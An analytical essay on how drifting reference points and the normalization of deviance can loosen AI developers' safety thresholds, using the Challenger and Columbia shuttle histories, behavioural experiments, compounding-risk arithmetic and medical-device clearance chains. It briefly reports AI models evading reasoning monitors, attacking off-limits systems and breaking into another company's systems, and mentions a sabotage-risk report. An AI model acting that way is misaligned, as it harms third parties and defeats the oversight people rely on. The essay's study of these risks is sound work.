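# Shifting Baselines and the Normalization of Deviance in Decisions to Scale AI Models

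## What a scale-up decision is and how its reference point moves

A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that moves with whatever people measure against it. In AI development, the problem arises when a company judges each new model mainly against its previous one. Managers may approve each model because it is only slightly riskier than the last. After enough approvals, the company can end up running a system that the same managers would have rejected at the start. Sociologists call a closely related process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat departures from its own safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. Diane Vaughan developed that idea in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* shuttle disaster, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models.

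### What a developer decides, and who decides it

Scaling an AI model means making it more capable. Anthropic (2023) used the term broadly in the first version of its safety policy, to cover both extra computation in training and better algorithms. A scale-up decision is a decision to train, use internally or release a model more capable than the developer's earlier ones. These are separate decisions with different dangers. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and it might also escape control while staff are using it. Release adds the danger that customers misuse it.

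Better algorithms can achieve the same results with less computation, so raw computation is a poor measure of how far a developer has scaled. Developers therefore use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a company that triples its computation and makes its methods three times as efficient, which amounts to a ninefold scale-up. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute that worried it, so that training could safely continue during testing.

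The fourfold rule determines only when to check a model. What the developer does next depends on a capability threshold, which describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. One such threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A developer could also adopt a risk threshold, which is a stated maximum probability of harm of a given severity. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but risk is much harder to measure than capability.

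Companies set out these thresholds in safety policies, most of which began as voluntary documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development. The law now covers some of what these policies contain. California requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and to comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document to meet those legal requirements and kept its own framework as the foundation.

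The chief executive usually makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose. At both companies, someone responsible for products and deadlines therefore also approves the scale-up.

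OpenAI made all of these decisions within about a month in the summer of 2026, over a model called Astra. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had also restarted a large training run, paused after AI agents in one of its tests broke into another company's systems, and had judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

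### Relative tests and absolute limits

A developer can judge a model like Astra with a relative test or an absolute limit. A relative test measures how much riskier or more capable the model is than a reference point, or baseline. An absolute limit sets a level of risk or capability that no model may exceed, whatever earlier models did.

Astra's launch involved both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) contains one plainly absolute finding, that the model meets the Critical threshold. Most of the other findings compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is harder to trick into breaking its rules, and across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. One comparison favored Sol. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of trouble, and is less likely to write anything incriminating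 there. These comparisons are useful, but "half as many as Sol" is reassuring only to a reader who already thinks Sol was acceptable. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack off-limits systems when given very hard tasks. Sol tried in 56% of runs, with its normal safeguards off, and Astra in none. Astra's result is meaningful even without the comparison to Sol.

An invented case shows how a relative test can go wrong. Suppose a company's current model has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster. The company lets managers approve a new model if it is at most 20% riskier than the one before. Over the next few years, it builds five models, each 20% riskier than the last.

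| Model | Yearly chance of disaster, per 1,000 | Relative test: at most 20% above the last model | Absolute limit: at most 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.00 | – | Within limit |
| A | 1.20 | Pass | Within limit |
| B | 1.44 | Pass | Within limit |
| C | 1.73 | Pass | Within limit |
| D | 2.07 | Pass | Over limit |
| E | 2.49 | Pass | Over limit |

Every model passes because it is only slightly riskier than the last, yet E is about two and a half times as risky as the starting model. The company's own rule would have forbidden a jump straight from the starting model to E. The verdict on E therefore depends on how many intermediate models come before it, which has no bearing on how dangerous E is. An absolute risk threshold of 2 in 1,000 would end the series at D.

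The problem comes from replacing the reference point after each approval, not from comparison itself. A moving reference is replaced by each newly approved model, while a fixed reference stays the same across decisions. If the invented company had compared every model with the starting one, the same 20% rule would have stopped it at B. Real policies also contain fixed references, and many limits that seem absolute are comparisons with what existed at a particular date. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be weapon maker with the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons.

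The example also makes both rules look easier to apply than they are, because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster to two decimal places. But a developer can run the same tests on two successive models and see which does worse. This is a legitimate advantage of relative tests and a large part of their appeal.

### Three things that can drift

In the invented company, only the comparison drifts. Now suppose the company adopts the absolute limit of 2, and model D has an estimated risk of 2.07. The managers might decide that 2 was a round number somebody picked years ago and raise the limit to 2.5. Or they might keep the limit, recheck the estimate, find an assumption that seems too pessimistic, and revise the estimate to 1.95. They could be right in either case. But D goes ahead, and the next model will be judged against a higher limit or with a more lenient method of estimation.

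So three things can move: the model used for comparison, the wording of the limit, and the evidence people accept as showing that a model has not reached the limit. An absolute limit avoids the first problem because it doesn't depend on a comparison model, but its wording and the accepted evidence can still move.

The reference point can shift without anyone deciding to change it. Once a developer releases a model, that model becomes the natural comparison for the next one. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that each uneventful release widens the unstated safety baseline for its successor. A stricter standard is harder to argue for when the last model met the looser one and nothing visibly went wrong.

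Published revisions to safety policies show how their wording drifts. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, and a three-day lapse is trivial. Still, the rule moved toward practice after practice had departed from it. In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded a threshold on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Reaching the threshold would now prompt only further testing and faster preparation, not automatically trigger stronger safeguards, because the company had concluded that the ability, at the level first described, did not warrant them. Revisions can also tighten a policy. Google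 DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and, as Flynn and colleagues report in a later update, a set of lower levels in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner.

Drift in the evidence is the hardest kind to see from outside because the text of the limit can stay the same. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

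Part of the difficulty is that tests become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer measure gains in ability. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Even a model twice as good could not score higher. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws, though its stated concern was that Astra might have seen the old ones in training.

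When a developer acts on a threshold also depends on how it treats uncertainty. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. With the same threshold wording, a developer that waited for proof that Astra had reached that level would have acted more than three weeks later.

### Drift without bad faith

This can happen even when everyone is honest and still cares about safety. Barkett and colleagues contrast the normalization of deviance with an older account of corporate failure, the "amoral calculator" who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of breaking a safety rule and decides to break it. In their reading of the *Challenger* case, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, a belief supported by the information and habits of thought their organization had given them.

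The paper names four mechanisms behind this. Schedules and commercial pressure make safety work look like an obstacle, past success reassures people more than it should, the division of labor keeps warnings from those who could act on them, and outside overseers gradually become collaborators. The paper finds all four in AI companies today, but it argues by analogy from three famous disasters. Disasters are a skewed sample, because organizations that loosened a standard and came to no harm rarely get an official inquiry. The paper also acknowledges that a record of reworded policies is equally consistent with an organization that is drifting and one that is learning as it goes. Anthropic's six-month interval could reflect either.

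### Drift is different from a race

Companies also lower their standards because a rival has lowered its own. This is a different process, though the result can look the same.

In 2023 Anthropic said in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. By 2026 it had changed its position, and it now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, so it cannot commit to its own recommendations for the industry unless others follow them. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Both companies are reasoning about marginal risk, the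 risk a model adds to what its reference point already poses, and here the reference point includes other companies' models. Their reasoning can be disputed, but each company at least knows that it is changing its standard and openly states why.

Drift has no such moment, and it can happen without a rival, whether in a government project with a monopoly or in a company far ahead of everyone else. The pressure that Barkett and colleagues describe at NASA came from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. Anthropic has committed that, if it holds a clear lead in highly capable AI, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development as needed to get one. That removes the race as an excuse, but Anthropic's own leadership would still judge whether the argument was strong enough, and the obvious standard would be the last argument it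 accepted.

The distinction between racing and drift matters for both remedies and diagnosis. A treaty, or a regulator with power over every developer, would remove much of the reason to race but could leave drift unchanged. To tell learning from normalization, Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. That check is sensible, but it would miss drift in a project that has no competitors. Racing and drift can also reinforce each other, as when a rival's release gives a company a new, more permissive reference point.

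An absolute limit is the obvious remedy for a moving comparison, but a limit chosen years ahead may turn out to be set at the wrong level, as Anthropic concluded about its replication threshold. The developer must then either hold back a model for little gain in safety or get used to editing its limits. People can also reword absolute limits and reinterpret the evidence. Anyone who sets or audits these rules therefore needs to know whether absolute limits still resist drift better than relative tests do, and by enough to justify the risk of setting them wrongly.

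## Recognizing accepted deviation in the NASA record and in experiments

An absolute limit can drift too, and the space shuttle's booster rockets are the best-documented case. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, with putty in front of them to keep burning gas away. According to *An Accident Rooted in History* (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them. The expected damage was therefore zero. NASA also had a written rule that most shuttle systems must be "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely if one part failed.

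The first standard NASA gave up for the joint was its written fail-safe rule. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, while Thiokol thought the effect was minor. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure in the motor passed 40% of its maximum. They reclassified the joint as lacking a dependable backup, which meant it violated the fail-safe rule. NASA waived the rule for the joint on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

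### How damage became acceptable

Before each launch, engineers presented problems to a series of review boards, the last at NASA headquarters. The table, based on the Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, lists the flights on which an O-ring eroded and how later reviews handled the damage. Field joints connect the booster's segments, and nozzle joints attach its exhaust nozzle.

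| Launch | Deepest erosion, inches | Joint temperature, °F | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 12, 1981 | 0.053 (field) | 70 | No mention until 1984 |
| Feb 3, 1984 | 0.040 (field) | 57 | "Acceptable" |
| Apr 6, 1984 | 0.034 (nozzle) | 63 | No mention at headquarters |
| Aug 30, 1984 | 0.046 (nozzle) | 70 | "Allowable" |
| Jan 24, 1985 | 0.038 (field) | 53 | "Acceptable risk" |
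| Apr 12, 1985 | 0.068 (nozzle) | 67 | No mention found |
| Apr 29, 1985 | 0.171 (nozzle) | 75 | "Closed" |
| Jun 17, 1985 | 0.023 (nozzle) | 70 | No mention found |
| Aug 27, 1985 | 0.064 (nozzle) | 76 | "Within experience base" |
| Oct 30, 1985 | 0.075 (nozzle) | 75 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| Nov 26, 1985 | 0.039 (nozzle) | 76 | "No anomalies" at headquarters |
| Jan 12, 1986 | 0.011 (nozzle) | 58 | "No anomalies" at headquarters |

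The first erosion in the field joints, the kind of joint that destroyed *Challenger*, was also the deepest before the accident. The damage did not get steadily worse, but the reasoning for accepting it changed. In March 1984 Thiokol and Marshall had an engineering argument. They calculated that at most 0.090 inches of a ring could burn away, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. The argument left a margin of only about 5%, but it set a limit that a flight could exceed. By late 1985 the standard was "within experience base", so managers were comparing each flight's damage with whatever earlier flights had survived.

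A flight on April 29, 1985, exceeded the limit. A nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the backup ring behind it also eroded. Inspectors found this only on June 25, eight days after another shuttle had flown. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a "launch constraint", a formal flag on a serious unsolved problem. He waived it for each of the next six flights and for *Challenger*.

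Mulloy's explanation was that the calculation assumed the first ring sealed, and this one never had, because putty could hide a bad seal during a low-pressure leak check. The remedy was to check at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that let gas reach the rings. As the pressure of the nozzle check went from 50 to 100 to 200, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the check could contribute to the damage.

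The October 30 flight is the clearest case of a shifting baseline. Its nozzle ring lost 0.075 inches, more than the 0.070-inch maximum calculated with a revised model. Reviewers passed it as within accepted experience, which by then included a loss of 0.171 inches.

In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol asked NASA to close its open O-ring problems, though nobody had fixed them. The Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why he would close a problem he was still working on. He replied that he had been asked to. On January 23, 1986, five days before *Challenger* flew, someone marked the problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

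### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of January 28 was about 26°F. In a teleconference the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F. That figure came from the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, when more soot had leaked past the rings than on any previous flight. Even the engineers arguing for caution were therefore taking their limit from a flight on which the rings had leaked badly. They had better evidence from a 1985 bench test, which measured how well a squeezed ring sprang back to follow the metal. At 100°F the ring kept contact throughout. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

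Testimony in the Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* describes how the burden of proof shifted. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation against launching, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, could not quantify his concern. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private, took about thirty, and reversed the recommendation. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that a motor was ready. That night his team ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail and could not do so.

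The flight record supported a stronger case against launching than anyone made. Field joints had shown heat damage, erosion or leakage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern without the undamaged flights for comparison. *Challenger* launched with its joints at about 31°F. A field joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

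### Bad reasoning or bad faith

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, thought the engineering argument was unsound from the start. Officials had noted that erosion on the January 1985 flight reached a third of the ring's radius, whereas in a test a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares this to a bridge designed to carry three times its normal load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the bridge has no safety factor left, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The ring was not supposed to erode either, so the erosion was already the kind of unexpected problem that a safety factor is meant to cover.

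He also criticized the model behind the predicted maximum. It relied on a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some data points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half. Erosion of twice the prediction was therefore unsurprising, even without the uncertainty about the gas jet.

Feynman found that NASA had also loosened its rules for certifying the shuttle's main engines. NASA at first required two sample engines to each run for twice the time it wanted to certify. But for one set of turbine blades, which had cracked after 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds rather than half that. Later tests found cracks as early as 1,150 seconds. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that they might have been right if cracks always grow slowly enough. But NASA had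 changed both the limit and the definition of failure in ways that favored flying.

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) disputes much of this. The Commission's main volume had led her to assume that managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. After working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in paperwork for components all over the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to state whether the remaining risks were acceptable. A waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review. The same engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had written the earlier analyses that found the boosters safe to fly.

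In Vaughan's account, each round of decisions had the same five steps. A sign of danger appeared, staff formally acknowledged it, engineers studied it, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The first acceptance set a numerical standard, and a successful flight turned that standard into a precedent. She gives two reasons why nobody broke the cycle. Engineers and managers saw compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of the job, and the reviews filtered out doubt as information moved up the hierarchy, an effect she calls structural secrecy. In February 1985, for instance, an 18-page analysis that linked leakage to cold had shrunk to one page by the time it reached headquarters, and that page did not mention temperature.

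Vaughan is persuasive on motive. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch, which made the dispute look simpler than it was. But her finding that engineers had analyzed the risk does not answer Feynman's complaint that the analysis was poor. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Vaughan explains why competent people believed the rings were safe and Feynman explains why that belief was unjustified. Her account is more worrying for anyone writing safety rules, because NASA's staff could properly use its fail-safe requirement, launch constraint and waiver procedure while the standard slipped.

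### The same pattern before Columbia

In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam and discounted it as the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

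Vaughan's *System Effects* finds that the foam had given the same kinds of misleading signals as the O-rings. When flights with little or no damage followed flights with more, engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. Others became so common that engineers took them as signs that the shuttle was working as expected. NASA was not simply reckless, since it did stop flying for problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It kept flying with problems that were ambiguous and that the shuttle had so far tolerated.

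The official investigation board agreed with Vaughan about the parallel, but this is not quite independent confirmation. She recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The foam history is a matter of record, though, and NASA repeated the pattern after an inquiry had described it in detail.

### What experiments add

Researchers can separate the effect of past success from the effects of schedules, budgets and hierarchy in an experiment but not in a historical case, though experiments are much more artificial.

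Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people, including NASA staff, to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped safety steps under time pressure. All participants read about the same decisions, but in some versions the mission succeeded, in others a design flaw caused trouble and the craft survived by luck, and in the rest the flaw destroyed it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who lost the craft. In a second task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although the stated odds of damage were the same.

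This is close to what happened with the O-rings, and it can happen without a deadline or a boss. Dillon and Tinsley, in later work with Matthew Cronin, found that people become more careful when the description of a near miss stresses how close it came to disaster. A report saying "the first ring failed and the backup was burning" might therefore prompt more caution than one marked "closed".

The evidence on gradual change is weaker. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009), in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, had participants approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. Participants approved more inflated estimates when the inflation grew in small steps than when it came in one jump. This resembles a shifting baseline on a small scale, but Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other studies, which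 she denies. The result therefore needs support from other laboratories, and the closest work partly conflicts with it. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found that participants were more likely to pay a serious bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they could work up to it. The two results can both be true, because these participants were choosing their own behavior rather than judging someone else's. Neither study tested engineers interpreting ambiguous data in good faith.

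### Telling learning from drift

Accepted deviations are easy to find in hindsight. The shuttle had about 60,000 parts, more than 700 of which were in the same top category of danger as the booster joints. Anomalies turned up on every mission, and engineers accepted many that never hurt anyone. If accepting an anomaly is enough to count as normalization of deviance, every shuttle flight was a case of it, and no one in 1985 could have used the concept to single out the O-rings as a concern.

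Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found normalization of deviance in every sector. This is good evidence that the pattern is common. But the review was qualitative and covered studies that had applied the concept, so it cannot show how often accepted deviations lead to disaster or turn out to be harmless.

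Revising a standard after experience can also be good engineering. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers studied the faults on special test rigs and corrected many of them. NASA was therefore learning from some problems during the same years that it was coming to accept others. Comparing the two cases suggests several checks that can be made without knowing the outcome.

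One sign of accepted deviation is that a looser standard rests only on the absence of disaster, since a short run of safe flights is weak evidence against a rare failure. The test of an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing provided further evidence, while the justification "within experience base" relied only on earlier flights having survived.

Another question is whether someone stated in advance what result would count against the decision, and then acted when it came. To its credit, Thiokol had stated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches. When the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, Mulloy gave a reason why the calculation had not applied. His hypothesis was reasonable, but it implied that the first ring would seal properly once crews used the higher-pressure check. On the last two flights before *Challenger*, soot got past a nozzle ring again. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, also told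 him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, he should have doubted it for the field joint too.

Reviewers should also compare results with the original expectation. In late 1985, reviewers who compared the rings with the previous year's flights saw nothing new, but a comparison with the design would have shown that parts never supposed to get hot were burning. It also helps to ask whether the problem is becoming rarer, as it did with the engines, and whether the people who want to proceed still have to justify doing so.

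An organization can fail one of these checks and still be right. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, it kept the original in view by listing the old interval in its public log. Its evidence for the change was weaker, because its complaint about rushed tests concerned the burden of the rule, not whether models had become safer to leave untested for longer. An auditor could justifiably ask for more evidence, but could not conclude from this that the company had drifted.

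### From boosters to AI companies

These checks are harder to apply to AI developers than to NASA. An inspector could measure an O-ring to a thousandth of an inch and compare the result with the design specification. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, it is often unclear whether a strange result from an AI model is a warning or ordinary behavior. The field also has no mature standard to deviate from, so whatever companies currently do tends to become the standard, and drift may leave no record of broken rules.

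Their direct evidence about AI companies is thin. They argue that the burden of proof has already reversed, as it did at NASA, and now falls on those urging caution rather than those urging speed. Three of the four works they cite as support were published between 2014 and 2018, before any of the current safety policies existed. They also point to researchers who resigned and publicly accused their employers of putting products ahead of safety. This testimony deserves weight, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample, and neither were the seven engineers who testified about *Challenger*.

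Their most concrete example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. It is not a very convincing example of normalization, because OpenAI responded by pausing training, whereas NASA never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings. A better test is whether OpenAI accepts similar but less dramatic behavior from its agents next time.

That leaves the analogy with past disasters. The paper lists a difference that favors the AI companies, which is that they employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA did. But it argues that awareness does not help much if schedules and reporting lines stay the same. The *Columbia* disaster supports that argument, since NASA had had 17 years to learn from *Challenger*.

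To get beyond analogy, Barkett and colleagues propose coding successive versions of companies' safety policies. They expect drift to make the language more permissive and entrench exceptions for competition, and learning to make thresholds more precise or stricter. This is worth doing, but a coder can't classify a change by its direction alone, because a company can also learn that a threshold was too strict. The coder would also need to know what evidence the company had when it made the change, and what it had earlier said would change its mind.

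A simpler proposal, and their most useful one for a scale-up decision, is that developers treat past releases as precedent rather than proof of safety, and produce new evidence for each more capable generation. The people who want to go ahead would have to show each time that it is safe, as Thiokol had always done before the night of January 27.

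## Adding up a series of approved steps

A developer that requires new evidence of safety for every release still has to decide how much risk each release may add. If it measures the added risk only against the last approved model, a series of small permitted increases can add up to any total, just as interest compounds.

### The growth a relative test allows

Suppose the first model has a risk of R₀, and each new model may be riskier than the last by at most a fraction d. After n approvals, the highest risk the test allows is:

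Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + d)ⁿ

If d is 10%, twenty approvals allow a risk 6.7 times the original. A stricter test only delays the increase, with a tenfold rise taking 48 approvals at 5% a step instead of 25 at 10%. For any level L above R₀, the test permits a model with a risk greater than L once n exceeds ln(L/R₀) ÷ ln(1 + d), which is finite whenever d is above zero.

In the formula, the increase in risk depends on the number of approvals rather than the time between them. Under the same rule, a developer that releases one model a year takes 20 years to reach 6.7 times the original risk, while one that releases a model every month takes 20 months.

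A rule of "no riskier than the last model" would solve the problem by setting d to zero if tests could detect any rise in risk. If they can't detect a rise of less than 10%, rises of nearly 10% will pass, much as they would under a rule that openly allowed them.

The formula gives the maximum increase in risk that the test permits, not a forecast. Better safeguards can make a new model safer than the last. A moving reference then has an advantage, because the next model is compared with the safer one. A comparison with the starting model would let a later model lose that improvement and still pass.

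### Risks that add up without growing

Repeated scale-ups are dangerous even if no model is riskier than the one before. Suppose each scale-up has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 scale-ups is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the chance starts at 1% and is 1.1 times as high at each step, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 steps is about 44%.

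An absolute limit of 1% per release would not prevent the 18% total risk from 20 releases, because every release complies with it. To keep the total to 1%, each release would have to stay near 0.05%. Whoever sets a risk threshold therefore has to specify how many decisions it covers.

These totals assume that each release carries a 1% chance even after all the earlier ones have gone well, which may be too pessimistic. The 1% might mostly reflect doubt about something all the models share, such as whether a method of containing them works. The first uneventful release would then be evidence that it works, and later releases would add less risk. In the extreme case, where the method either always works or always fails, the total stays at 1%. This argument is reasonable when the models are similar, but a more capable model may defeat a method that contained earlier ones.

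### A review that never comes due

The choice of reference also determines when a closer review happens. Suppose a developer must do a full safety review whenever effective compute rises fourfold, and each new model uses three times as much as the last.

| Step | Effective compute (start = 1) | Rise since last model | Rise since last reviewed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3× | 3× |
| 2 | 9 | 3× | 9×, review |
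| 3 | 27 | 3× | 3× |
| 4 | 81 | 3× | 9×, review |
| 5 | 243 | 3× | 3× |
| 6 | 729 | 3× | 9×, review |

If each new model becomes the reference for the next, every measured increase is threefold and the review never happens, even though six steps multiply effective compute by 729. If the reference is the last reviewed model, every second step triggers a review. The two rules may differ only in the phrase that defines the reference, so an auditor should read that phrase first.

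Even the better rule triggers the review too late here, because the increase passes fourfold partway through the second step and the review comes at ninefold. Checking during a training run, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023, fixes that. Another problem arises if reviewers ask only whether the model is slightly riskier than the last reviewed one. The reference point then moves after every review, and risk compounds as before, in fewer, larger steps.

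### How little a clean record proves

Managers will have a run of approvals and no catastrophe long before the total becomes dangerous, but such a record can be weak evidence of safety. Suppose every release has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten clean releases is then (1 − p)¹⁰. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out a value of p only if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 26%, so ten clean releases, taken alone, cannot rule out a one-in-four chance of catastrophe per release. At 7% per release, a developer would still have nearly even odds of a clean record after ten.

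For longer records, the upper bound can be estimated as 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples above 30. By that rule, a developer would need about 300 clean releases to bring the bound down to 1%. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster, so the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 12% per flight.

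The 26% figure is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. Thorough testing may give someone good reason to put the risk far below that, but the record alone does not. The medical guide also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. Ten releases in two years leave little time for a slow or hidden harm to appear.

All of this assumes that the ten models are alike, but a developer scales up in order to make them different. Without that assumption, the record is compatible, by the same 5% convention, with nine harmless models and a tenth that had a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe. The record also sets no upper limit on the risk from the eleventh.

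For common harms, a developer should count conversations rather than releases, since customers use each model many millions of times. If a million conversations of a certain kind pass without an incident, and the developer would have noticed one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three incidents per million. But a catastrophe that depends on an ability the model lacks will not show up in any number of conversations, and the next model may have that ability.

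### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

In the United States, a company can bring a medical device to market through the 510(k) route by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, "substantially equivalent" means at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and the chain can go back to devices that predate the 1976 law that set up the system.

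*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. The implant's ancestry went back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 hip sockets. Regulators had never assessed many of these devices for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some because they performed badly. A company could even cite a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, provided the FDA had not formally removed it from the market and no court had found it adulterated or misbranded.

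In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled it worldwide that year.

The hip implant is weaker evidence of compounding than it first appears, because nobody measured how safety changed from one device to the next and so we can't tell whether many small losses added up. Each comparison relied on the assumption that the previous device was safe, and the chain did not start from a tested device. A company could also claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices, which gives little evidence of how those parts behave together.

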